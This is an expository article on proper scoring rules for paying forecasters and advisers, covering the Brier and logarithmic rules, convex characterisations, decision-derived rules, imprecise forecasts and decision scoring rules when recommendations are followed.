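# Scoring Rules as Pay for Decision-Makers, and What Can Be Guaranteed When Computation Is Limited

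## What a scoring rule pays for and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a payment from a probability forecast and the event that followed. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to grade weather forecasts. Economists now use them to find out what people believe, and public forecasting tournaments use them to rank contestants (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The subject draws on statistics and mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interest also serve the designer's. Its central result is that, under some formulas, a forecaster who wants to maximize their average payment can do no better than state the probability they actually hold.

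That result concerns a forecaster who has no influence on the outcome. A consultant who predicts the profit from a merger usually also recommends for or against it, and the recommendation affects which profits anyone can observe. Other forecasters dislike risk, care which decision is made, or would need more computation than is available to work out their forecast. Each of these cases requires a change to the payment, and limited computation also requires a different definition of a good decision-maker.

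### One forecast of rain

In the simplest case, a principal needs a decision made well and pays an adviser (many papers say "expert") for a forecast or a recommendation. Suppose the principal is planning an outdoor concert and asks the adviser how likely it is to rain that day. The adviser believes the probability is p and reports r, which may differ from p. On the day of the concert, both see the outcome y, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and the principal pays the adviser S(r, y), the amount set by the scoring rule.

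Paying an adviser the probability they gave to the outcome that happened encourages them to exaggerate. Under this rule, an adviser who reports a probability r of rain receives r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on probabilistic reasoning under constraints, uses this rule as its example of a bad one. An adviser who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.70 from claiming to be certain of rain. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, so the principal learns only whether the belief is above or below one half.

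A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief the adviser might hold, an honest report maximises the expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. A flat fee is proper in the weak sense, since honesty costs the adviser nothing, but then neither does lying. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a less trivial case, the zero-one rule, which pays 1 whenever the outcome that the forecast rated likeliest occurs. An adviser who believes 0.7 expects the same 0.7 from reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. (Usage varies a little: the thesis reserves the word "proper" for what most of the literature calls strictly proper.)

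The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. In a version that pays between 0 and 1, it is

S(r, y) = 1 − (y − r)².

To see why honesty wins, average over the two outcomes. With probability p it rains and the adviser loses (1 − r)² from the full payment of 1; with probability 1 − p it stays dry and the adviser loses r². The expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which multiplies out to p − 2pr + r², and that is the same as p(1 − p) + (r − p)². So the expected payment is

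1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report appears only in the last term. An honest adviser makes that term zero, and a report of r under belief p costs (r − p)² in expectation. For an adviser who believes 0.7 the figures are these:

| Report r | Payment if it rains | Payment if dry | Expected payment | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
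| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

An adviser who shades a forecast slightly loses little: shading it by a tenth loses one hundredth of the maximum payment. The small size of this penalty matters a good deal when the adviser has another reason to shade the forecast.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote the rule as a penalty that adds the squared errors on "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. He worried that forecasters were "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He illustrated the score with ten forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's penalty averaged 0.19. Someone who could not tell the occasions apart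 and said 0.3 every time would have averaged 0.42, and someone who said 0.2 every time would have averaged 0.44. The gap of 0.02 between these two is twice (0.3 − 0.2)², which is the same loss formula doubled by Brier's scale, with the observed frequency in place of the belief.

The other standard rule, the logarithmic rule, gives the adviser ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. These scores are never positive, so a principal who wants to pay the adviser adds a constant. No constant is large enough to keep the payment from ever being negative, because an adviser who reports 0 for an event that then happens scores minus infinity. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper rule (up to rescaling) whose score depends solely on the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurred.

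### The curve behind every proper rule

All proper rules come from a single construction, which can be drawn as a graph for a yes-or-no forecast. The horizontal axis is the adviser's belief p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is expected payment. Each report r the adviser could make gives a straight line on this graph, because its expected payment, p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0), is linear in p. The line runs from height S(r, 0) at the left edge to height S(r, 1) at the right edge.

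An adviser with belief p picks the report whose line is highest at p. The highest points across all values of p form a convex curve, one that never bends downward, because the upper edge of a set of straight lines always has that shape. If the rule is proper, the line for report r must be among the highest when the belief is r. That line therefore touches the curve at r and never rises above it, so it is a tangent.

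Call the curve G. Its height G(p) is what an honest adviser with belief p expects to earn. The construction also runs the other way, and this is the useful direction for a designer. Draw any convex curve, let the adviser report r, draw the tangent at r, and pay the height at which it meets the right edge if the event happens and the height at which it meets the left edge if it does not:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)

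S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches. Their only technical condition is that payments be finite, except that the adviser may score minus infinity when something happens that the report gave probability zero. Where the curve has a corner, several lines touch it without crossing, and the designer may use any of them.

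The quadratic rule comes from G(p) = 1 − p + p², a shallow bowl-shaped curve that equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to 0.75 at p = 0.5. At r = 0.7, its height is 0.79 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent at that point reaches 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.51 at p = 0, which are the two payments in the table. The zero-one rule comes from a V-shaped curve. Each arm of the V is straight, so all beliefs along it share one tangent, and the adviser has no reason to prefer one report on that arm over another.

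The picture also shows how much an adviser expects to lose by lying. An adviser who believes p but reports r gets the height at p of the tangent drawn at r, instead of the curve's height at p. The expected loss is the vertical gap between the two, called the Bregman divergence. For the quadratic rule it is (r − p)², however near p is to 0 or 1. For the logarithmic rule it is p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which grows steep when r is close to 0 or 1.

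The choice of rule matters because the same gap also measures how much expected pay a forecaster loses through an honest error. Take two events, one with a true chance of 1% and one with a true chance of 50%. Forecaster A says 0.1% and 50%; forecaster B says 1% and 55%. Under the quadratic rule, A loses about 0.0001 and B loses 0.0025, so A ranks higher. Under the logarithmic rule, A loses 0.014 and B loses 0.005, so B ranks higher. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data does not remove disagreements of this kind. Strict propriety guarantees that the true probability earns the highest expected score, but it does not determine how to rank wrong forecasts. To rank those, the principal has to know which errors would do damage, and one way to settle this is to build the rule from the decision that the forecast will serve.

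With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over the set of probability distributions, and the tangent becomes a plane. The adviser receives the height of the plane at the corner of that set representing the outcome that occurred. A principal can also ask for a quantity instead of a probability. Paying −(x − y)² for a forecast x of tomorrow's rainfall y makes the adviser report the mean of his or her beliefs about y. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, no payment makes an adviser report a variance truthfully if that is all the adviser reports, but a principal can ask for the mean of y and the mean of y² and calculate the variance from them.

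McCarthy published the characterisation in 1956 without proofs. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it using convex analysis. Savage gave his own version in the same year. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) records that he deliberately excluded the logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good had proposed in 1952, because of its infinite penalties. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem allows it. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open still scores its contestants by Brier's rule, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic rule.

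The principal can multiply every payment in a proper rule by the same positive number, or add a constant, and the rule stays proper. The principal can also add an amount that depends only on the outcome, such as a bonus of 10 whenever it rains, as long as the adviser has no control over the outcome. Other adjustments that seem harmless can make the rule improper. Weather services often convert scores into "skill scores", which divide the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

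### What the guarantee takes for granted

That is one of several conditions. The proof that honesty pays uses only the expected payment and a fixed belief p, so it holds for an adviser whose best report depends on nothing else.

The adviser has to be risk-neutral, which means caring only about the expected payment. In the table, an adviser who believes 0.7 and reports it gets either 0.91 or 0.51, while a report of 0.5 pays 0.75 for certain. A risk-averse adviser may give up the extra 0.04 of expected payment for that certainty, and the principal then gets a forecast that is too close to 0.5.

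Apart from his pay under the rule, the adviser must have no stake in anything his report could affect. He can have a stake in the weather itself. An umbrella seller earns more when it rains, whatever he reports, so this income, like the bonus of 10, doesn't change which report is best for him. But suppose the adviser runs the bar at a concert that goes ahead only if the reported chance of rain is 0.6 or less. If he believes the chance is 0.7, reporting 0.6 lowers his expected pay by 0.01, so he will lie if the bar's takings are worth more than that.

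The adviser must also be unable to change the outcome the principal observes. This holds for rain, but not for a manager's forecast that her own project will finish on time. The first payment formula minus the second is G′(r), so the slope of the tangent is how much more the adviser earns if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a manager who has reported 0.3 earns 0.4 more if the project is late, so she has a reason to delay it. The principal can create a similar problem by acting on the forecast. If he drops the project on her advice, nobody finds out whether it would have finished on time, and a rule that is strictly proper when the forecast doesn't affect what happens may no longer reward the truth.

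The theorem also assumes that the adviser already has the belief, at no cost. Under the quadratic rule, someone who thinks rain as likely as not expects 0.75, and someone who knows the answer gets 1. Finding out is therefore worth at most 0.25 to the adviser. If it costs more, the adviser will honestly report 0.5 and the principal will learn nothing about whether it will rain. Even a belief that comes free is rarely a precise number. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, doubts that most people could say whether their degree of belief is 0.601 or 0.599, and adds that the wording of a question can shift their answer. The imprecision matters little, since an error of 0.002 lowers the expected payment by 0.000004 under the quadratic rule and would change few decisions. Wording can shift the answer much more, and payment on the outcome will not correct a shift that the adviser does not notice.

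Finally, the adviser has to be able to compute the belief. An ideal reasoner's p is whatever the evidence implies, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, because it requires a sum over every combination of the things that might be true. Real advisers stop early or use approximations. In the 85 rain forecasts Brier tabulated, rain tended to follow the higher stated probabilities, but he still concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale. An adviser whose evidence supports 0.9, but who has only reached 0.6 when the report is due, will report 0.6 in good faith and lose the same 0.09 in expectation as one who worked out 0.9 and lied by reporting 0.6.

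## Deriving a scoring rule from the decision it serves

A principal who asks for the chance of rain usually has something to decide, and that decision can supply the scoring rule. Write U(a, y) for what the principal gets from action a when the outcome is y. When the adviser reports r, the principal works out which action would be best if r were the true probability, calls it a*(r), and pays the adviser what that action brings:

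S(r, y) = U(a*(r), y).

This rule is proper. An adviser who believes p wants the action with the highest expected payoff under p. An honest report selects that action, and no other report can select a better one. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, proves this and also the converse. For any proper rule, one can treat the report as the action and the score as its payoff, and honesty is then the best action. The converse is little more than relabelling, but it means that every proper rule penalizes errors the way some decision would. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls the construction a "revelation principle", because the adviser only has to reveal a belief and the rule simulates the best decision for it. The principal need not carry out the action, provided that U is known and y will be visible either way.

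On the graph from the previous section, each action is a straight line, and the curve G is the upper edge of these lines. With a finite list of actions, G is made of straight pieces, with a corner at each belief where the best action changes. As with the zero-one rule, all reports along one piece earn the same, so the rule is not strictly proper. A strictly proper rule needs a different best action for each belief, which requires a continuum of actions.

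### Whether to hire a tent

Suppose that rain would do damage of 1 to an uncovered stage and that a tent, which costs c, would prevent all of it. The principal gets −c with the tent and −y without it. Without the tent the expected payoff is −p, so the principal should hire it when p is at least c. With c = 0.3, an adviser who believes the chance of rain is 0.2 faces these payments:

| Report r | Action | Payment if it rains | Payment if dry | Expected payment |
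|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No tent | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | No tent | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | Tent | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | Tent | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A fixed fee of 1 would prevent negative payments. The adviser loses 0.1 by pushing the principal into hiring the tent, but nothing by reporting 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The tie is harmless for this decision because the principal does the same thing either way. But if the price of the tent drops to 0.15 after the forecast is in, the principal needs to know whether the adviser's belief was 0.1 or 0.2, and the adviser had no reason to report the right one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, note that an experimenter who elicits beliefs with one proper rule can safely score them with another. The tent example shows that this is safe only if the first rule is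 strictly proper.

### Many thresholds at once

Now suppose the concert has a great many stalls. Rain would do damage of 1 at each, and the cost of covering a stall varies evenly from 0 to 1. A report of r leads the principal to cover every stall whose cost is at most r. The bill for the covers is the integral of c from 0 to r, which is r²/2, and the remaining share of the stalls, 1 − r, each lose y. So the adviser's payment is

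−r²/2 − (1 − r)y = −(y − r)²/2 − y/2,

where the two sides agree because y is 0 or 1 and so y² = y. The first term on the right is half the squared error, the penalty in the Brier score. The second depends only on the weather, and no report can change it. Averaging over rules that are not strict has produced one that is.

The stalls also explain why the quadratic rule penalizes small errors so lightly. A small error changes few decisions, and in those the two options had nearly equal expected value. If the adviser believes 0.7 and reports 0.5, the principal wrongly leaves open the stalls with costs between 0.5 and 0.7. Leaving open a stall with cost c loses 0.7 − c in expectation, and together these losses come to 0.02, half of the 0.04 that the quadratic rule deducts for the same misreport.

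Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted version of this average. (*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Shuford and colleagues with the original study, in 1966.) Give decisions with cost c the weight w(c), and count only the expense that a perfect forecast would have avoided. If it rains, the principal has lost 1 − c on each stall left open. If it stays dry, the principal has wasted c on each stall covered. The adviser's penalty for reporting r is then

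- if it rains: the integral of (1 − c)·w(c) from r to 1
- if it stays dry: the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to r

Merkle and Steyvers work through the two standard cases in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*. A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to scale. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) turns the first integral into −ln r and the second into −ln(1 − r), which gives the logarithmic rule. A rule built this way is strictly proper as long as the weight is not zero over a whole interval.

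The weight is also visible on the graph. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), w(c) is the second derivative of the convex curve at c, or how sharply the curve bends there. The quadratic rule's curve, 1 − p + p², bends equally everywhere. The curve for the single tent is straight except for one corner at 0.3.

### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights specifies which decisions the forecast will serve and how much each one matters. In *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013), a single spike of weight represents one application with one threshold, several spikes represent a few applications, and a smooth curve represents a continuous range of them.

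We can use this method to compare the two forecasters in the previous section, whom the quadratic and logarithmic rules ranked in opposite orders. Forecaster A said 0.1% for an event with a true chance of 1%. That forecast misleads anyone whose protection costs between 0.1% and 1% of the possible loss, such as a householder deciding whether to insure against fire. Forecaster B said 55% when the true chance was 50%, which misleads only people whose protection costs between 50% and 55% of the possible loss. The logarithmic rule gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, while the quadratic rule weights them equally. An insurer should therefore prefer B, and someone whose decision thresholds are near 50% should prefer A.

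An evaluator who does not choose the weights still uses some implicitly. For example, many researchers grade classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cites Hand's result that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure also averages over decision thresholds, with an undesirable distribution of costs.

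The choice of scoring rule can change how forecasters rank, although Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that different rules lead to essentially the same rankings. Merkle and Steyvers tested this on forecasts of world events by members of the public. They used several strictly proper rules to rank ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. The rank correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings was only 0.15. One person came third by the Brier score but last by the logarithmic rule, having made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Another came sixth by the Brier score but first by a rule that put most of its weight on thresholds around 0.75.

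Ten people are a small sample, and rankings change easily when scores are close, but the result also depended on the rule in a larger comparison of 624 forecasters with the crowd's average forecast. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score but only 333 under a rule that weighted low thresholds heavily. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, and the second rule penalized it for the changes it missed. Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend the second rule because, although it is formally strict, it gives nearly equal scores to all forecasts above about 0.7 for a given outcome.

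### The logarithmic rule as a betting record

The logarithmic rule also comes from a single decision about how to divide a stake. Suppose that in a market, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs m, and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry costs 1 − m. A bettor puts a fraction r of her wealth into rain tickets and the rest into dry ones. If it rains, her wealth is multiplied by r/m, and the logarithm of that factor is ln r − ln m. If it stays dry, the logarithm is ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − m). The logarithm of her wealth therefore changes by the logarithmic score of r minus that of the market price m, which she does not control.

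A bettor correctly believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and bets on rain and on no rain each cost 0.5 per unit of payout. If she stakes 0.7 of her wealth on rain and the rest on no rain each time, she multiplies her wealth by 1.4 on wet days and 0.6 on dry ones, and over many rounds it grows by about 8.6% a round. If she stakes 0.9 on rain and the rest on no rain, her expected wealth after one round is higher, at 1.32 times the original instead of 1.16. But she now multiplies her wealth by 1.8 on wet days and 0.2 on dry ones, and in the long run she loses about 7% a round. If she stakes everything on rain, she loses all her wealth on the first dry day, which corresponds to the logarithmic rule's score of minus infinity.

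Merkle and Steyvers call a person with these preferences a "Kelly bettor", and report a disagreement about whether a scoring rule should imitate one. Johnstone counted the severity towards confident mistakes as an advantage because it matches these preferences. Selten counted it as a defect because an average score can never recover from a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1. Selten's objection is strong for a contest among people who may mistype a number, but much weaker for a principal who actually reinvests everything at each round.

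The betting account and the threshold account describe the same quantity. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this numerically in a betting game. One forecast, formed by averaging, fell short of an oracle by 0.0891 bits a round. Summing its extra losses at every threshold c, with weights 1/(c(1 − c)), gave the same number.

### Paying with a share of the business

When the principal has one decision in view, the simplest way to use it is to give the adviser a part of the result. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace this idea to Savage's 1971 paper, where it appears as sharing the business. The payment is

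k·U(a*(r), y) + a fixed fee,

where k is the adviser's share. Suppose rain would cost the concert 100,000 and the tent costs 30,000. An adviser with a 2% share loses 2,000 if it rains on an uncovered stage and 600 if the principal hires the tent, so a fee of 2,000 covers the worst case. At a belief of 0.2, an exaggerated forecast that leads to hiring the tent costs the principal 10,000 in expectation and the adviser 200.

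Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011), in *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, develop scoring rules for a decision-maker who consults an expert about a probability. The rules encourage honesty and also reward sharpness (forecasts closer to 0 or 1) in a way that aligns the expert's interests with the decision-maker's. Where the formula is awkward or unobtainable, they compute the rule numerically and suggest showing it to the expert as a graph or table. They think a graph or table may be worth using even for standard rules.

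A share of the principal's result also aligns the adviser's interest in gathering information with the principal's. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* makes the general point that strictly proper rules reward expertise as well as honesty, but a share rewards only the expertise that the principal can use. Suppose the adviser believes 0.2 and could consult a radar image that will move this belief to 0 with probability 0.6 or to 0.5 with probability 0.4. The image raises the principal's expected result by 8,000, because the principal would hire the tent only in the second case, and it raises the adviser's expected pay by 160. A different image, which would move the belief to 0.15 or 0.25, changes no decision and so is worth nothing to either of them, although the quadratic rule would still raise the adviser's expected pay slightly.

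A share can also protect a principal who has no idea what the experts might discover. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition with Worst-Case Guarantees* (2020) shows that paying each expert a fixed fraction of profits limits how far the outcome can fall short of the best achievable one. A plain share does not reveal how good the adviser expects the outcome to be. The next section shows how selling shares at rising prices can reveal this.

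### When the forecast is a range

An adviser may have no single probability to report. If weather stations disagree, the adviser may believe only that the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7. Singh and colleagues model such a belief as a set of probability distributions and ask whether any payment can elicit the set.

Under the obvious definition of honesty, no scoring rule can reward an adviser for truthfully reporting a set of distributions. This definition, used by Singh and colleagues, requires a truthful report to have at least as high an expected payment as any other report under every distribution in the adviser's set. If an adviser knows nothing, the set contains every distribution, so reporting the full set must pay at least as much in expectation under any distribution p as reporting exactly p. But an adviser who believes exactly p must expect at least as much from reporting p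 as from reporting the full set. The two reports therefore have the same expected pay under p, and this holds for every p. Singh and colleagues extend the argument to every other set and conclude that the payment cannot depend on the report at all.

To get around this, they have the principal announce in advance how the decision will use a range. Suppose the tent is worth hiring above a probability of 0.3, and the adviser reports a range from 0.1 to 0.4. A principal who averages the two ends gets 0.25 and doesn't hire the tent, while one who prepares for the worst case uses 0.4 and hires it. If the adviser knows which method the principal will use and judges her own pay the same way, a share of the result is again a proper payment. It still isn't strict, because under the worst-case method an adviser with that range does equally well by reporting 0.4 alone.

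Their remedy is to randomise. The principal tells the adviser only the distribution of a weight λ, draws λ after the report, and then acts on λ times the lower end of the reported range plus 1 − λ times the upper end. If the weight were always one half, a range from 0.3 to 0.7 would earn as much as one from 0.4 to 0.6. When every weight is possible, only a report with both ends correct gives the best action for every draw.

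The result needs stronger conditions than Singh and colleagues state. They require a unique best action at every belief, but beliefs of 0.1 and 0.2 both have "no tent" as their unique best action, and the adviser earns the same from either report. Their proof in effect relies on different beliefs having different best actions, which is impossible with the finite list of actions in their set-up. The result also requires the adviser to weigh her own uncertainty with whatever λ the principal draws. If she instead settles on the midpoint of her range, she does best to report only the midpoint, and the principal never learns how wide the range was.

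### One decision or many

A rule fitted to a single decision concentrates the adviser's incentive at the decision threshold, where the principal needs it. Under the quadratic rule, the adviser who ran the concert's bar lost only 0.01 by reporting 0.6, which let the concert go ahead, instead of his true belief of 0.7. Under a rule with all its weight at 0.6 and the same range of payments, the same lie costs him 0.1, ten times as much. However, this rule gives him no incentive to be accurate elsewhere, and the principal has to know the threshold before asking. If the true threshold turns out to be 0.4, the payment gives the adviser no reason to distinguish 0.35 from 0.45.

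When the principal knows the costs only roughly, Merkle and Steyvers suggest a family of weights shaped like a beta distribution. The designer sets the centre, c, from the relative cost of a false alarm and a miss, then sets the spread according to how certain the costs are. In their data, rankings depended mostly on the centre when it was between about 0.2 and 0.8. For more extreme centres the spread mattered too, and they advise trying several values on artificial forecasts that resemble the real ones.

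They also point out that a tailored rule needs a decision-maker who can state what each action is worth. No one can do that for a published forecast of world events that thousands of people will use for different purposes. A strict rule with weight across the whole range is safer there. The work Wu describes on forecasts with low regret for every user, covered in a later section, starts from the same difficulty.

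A principal with one important decision and some minor ones can combine the two kinds of rule, because the sum of a proper rule and a strictly proper one is strictly proper. If nine tenths of the adviser's pay comes from the threshold rule at 0.6 and one tenth from the quadratic rule, the barkeeper's lie still costs him 0.091, and he has a small reason to report 0.35 rather than 0.45 when he believes 0.35.

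## Paying an adviser whose recommendation will be followed

Hiring a tent doesn't affect whether it rains on the concert, so the principal can score a forecast of rain whether or not she hires one. In many other decisions, she can only score a forecast about the option she chose. Suppose she asks an adviser which headliner to book for next summer and how the concert will go with that act, and she books whoever he names. Next summer she learns what that concert earned, but neither of them learns what another act would have earned.

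In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments keep an adviser honest when his recommendation will be followed. The principal wants the highest expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is for her. The adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The principal takes that action, sees what happens, and pays him by a formula fixed in advance, called a decision scoring rule. The rule is proper if the adviser can do no better than to recommend the action he believes is best for her and forecast its outcome honestly.

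The difficulty comes from what she can observe. A small investor who asks which company's stock to buy can look up every stock's price afterwards, so the rules of the previous sections still work. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states more generally that ordinary scoring fails when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the action she took, because the advice then determines which outcome she observes. She could avoid this by sometimes choosing at random, as the next section explains, but then she would sometimes have to book an act she believes is worse.

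### Why the Brier score rewards a bad recommendation

With several possible outcomes, the quadratic rule pays twice the probability the adviser gave the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all his probabilities. This is 1 minus Brier's original penalty. An honest adviser expects to earn the sum of the squares.

Suppose the best act would earn the principal 0, 40,000, 80,000 or 120,000, each with probability 1/4, and another act is certain to earn nothing. If the adviser forecasts honestly, he expects to be paid 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 for recommending the first act and is certain to be paid 1 for recommending the second, so he recommends the act that earns the principal nothing. With m equally likely outcomes, his expected pay for recommending the first act is 1/m, so finer forecasts make the problem worse.

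The adviser still describes truthfully whichever act he recommends, as the rule was designed to ensure. But he can choose which of the two acts to recommend, and he earns more by choosing the one whose outcome is easier to forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes the same conflict, in which an adviser who wants to predict accurately gains by steering the principal towards predictable actions.

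The principal still has this problem if she asks for a forecast of every option and chooses for herself. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. Its adviser believes that solar would make a profit with probability 1/3 and wind with probability 2/5. If he reports this, the company picks wind, and his expected payment under the quadratic rule is 0.52. If he claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar, so his claim about wind is never tested and his expected payment rises to about 0.56.

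For a project that can only succeed or fail, the graph from the first section shows the fault. The curve's height at p is an honest adviser's expected payment, and this adviser, unlike a weather forecaster, can change p by choosing which action to recommend. The quadratic rule's curve, 1 − p + p², falls until p = 0.5 and then rises. If one action succeeds with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.1, he expects 0.76 for recommending the better action and 0.91 for recommending the worse one.

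Any rule that treats success and failure alike has this defect, because its curve is equally high at 0.2 and 0.8. *Beyond Self-Resolution* credits Othman and Sandholm with the corresponding impossibility result for a principal who always chooses the option with the best forecast.

### Only the expected utility can be elicited

A share of the profits would make the adviser recommend the best action, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no combination of a share and a bonus for accuracy is exactly proper. A proper rule can strictly reward him for truthfully reporting the recommended action's expected utility, but not for truthfully reporting anything else about its outcome, such as the variance of the profit or the probability of a loss.

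First, an honest adviser must expect the same payment for recommending either of two actions with the same expected utility. Suppose two actions both have an expected profit of £60,000, but an honest adviser expects to earn more by recommending the first. If the second action's expected profit rises by a few pounds, his expected payment for recommending it hardly changes, because an honest adviser's expected payment varies continuously with his belief. He therefore still recommends the first action, although the second is now better for the principal, so the rule is not proper. An honest adviser's expected payment therefore depends only on the expected utility m of the action he recommends, and we denote it by F(m).

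Second, a false forecast with the right average costs him nothing. Suppose he is sure that the profit will be 60,000, but reports that 0, 60,000 and 120,000 are equally likely. His false forecast mixes the truth, with weight one third, and an even gamble between 0 and 120,000, with weight two thirds. All three distributions have the same average, so an honest report of any of them earns F(60,000).

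When the three-way forecast is true, it earns F(60,000). That amount is a weighted average of what the same report earns if the profit is certain to be 60,000 and what it earns if the profit is an even gamble. Neither of these can exceed F(60,000), because an honest report would earn exactly that in each case and the rule is proper. Since their average is F(60,000), both must equal F(60,000). So an adviser who is sure of 60,000 earns as much from the false three-way forecast as from an honest forecast.

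This argument requires the false forecast to give positive probability to every outcome that could actually occur. The principal can therefore still fine an adviser who gave probability zero to an outcome that then occurs, because an honest adviser never expects to pay that fine. The theorem also excludes beliefs under which the expected utility equals the best or worst possible utility.

The theorem is about exact propriety, and a principal may be content with slightly less. Suppose she pays the adviser 2% of the profit plus a quadratic-rule bonus of up to 100. Once he has picked an act, his forecast doesn't affect his share of the profit, so the bonus gives him a strict incentive to forecast the whole distribution honestly. The bonus may also tempt him to recommend a more predictable act, but he can gain less than 100 in bonus by doing so, and he loses 2% of any expected profit he gives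 up. He will therefore never recommend an act whose expected profit is 5,000 or more below the best. For a concert expected to earn 60,000, a possible loss of less than 5,000 in expected profit may well be a reasonable price for a full forecast.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a related exception, which arises because the first step of their argument relies on the payment being a single number. An adviser who cared first about his share, and about accuracy only to break exact ties, could be fully honest about both his recommendation and his forecast.

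### Why the payment is a straight line

Because of this theorem, the adviser need only report the expected utility, m, with his recommendation. Apart from degenerate cases, the payment can then depend only on m and the utility y that the principal actually obtains. For a given m, if a concert in a heatwave and one in drizzle are worth the same to her, she must pay the adviser the same for both.

For a given report, the payment must also be a straight line in y. Suppose two lotteries differ in only one branch, which gives a certain utility x in the first lottery and a gamble with average x in the second. We choose the branch they share so that both lotteries have average m. An honest adviser reports m for both and, by the first step above, expects F(m) from both. The shared branch pays the same in each, so the certain x and the gamble must also pay the same on average. Only a straight line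 has this property for every gamble.

An adviser paid with something like a stock option can gain by recommending a worse act. Suppose he gets 1% of any profit above 50,000. One act is certain to earn 60,000, and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 100,000. The first pays him 100 and the second pays him 250 on average, so he recommends the second, which earns the principal 10,000 less on average. A cap on his pay instead makes him too cautious.

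The slope of the line, f(m), cannot be negative, or the adviser would gain by recommending the worst action. If it is zero, he doesn't care which action she takes. She therefore needs a positive slope to give him a strict reason to recommend the best action.

The slope also must not fall as the reported mean rises. For example, an adviser whose best action has a mean of 0.6 could report 0.4 and expect F(0.4) + 0.2·f(0.4), so F(0.6) must be at least that much. An adviser whose best action has a mean of 0.4 could report 0.6 and expect F(0.6) − 0.2·f(0.6), so F(0.4) must be at least that much. Adding the two conditions gives f(0.6) ≥ f(0.4).

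These requirements lead to the general formula

s(m, y) = f(m)·(y − m) + F(m), where F′ = f,

and every f that is never negative and never falls gives a proper rule. (Where f jumps, F has a corner, as in the first section.) Whatever the adviser reports, he expects at least as much from a better action, because the line does not slope down. Once he has chosen the action, he can do no better than report its true mean, because F is convex and each payment line is a tangent to it.

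This is the tangent construction again, with expected utility on the horizontal axis instead of probability. The curve must also never slope downward. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) develops the construction for any setting in which the expected payment is linear in the adviser's beliefs. Oesterheld and Conitzer apply it here to obtain one of their characterisations.

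### A rule in numbers

The simplest rule that elicits the mean sets f(m) = m. Then F(m) = m²/2 and

s(m, y) = my − m²/2.

Suppose utility ranges from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, and the two available acts have mean utilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| True mean of the recommended act | Reported mean | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
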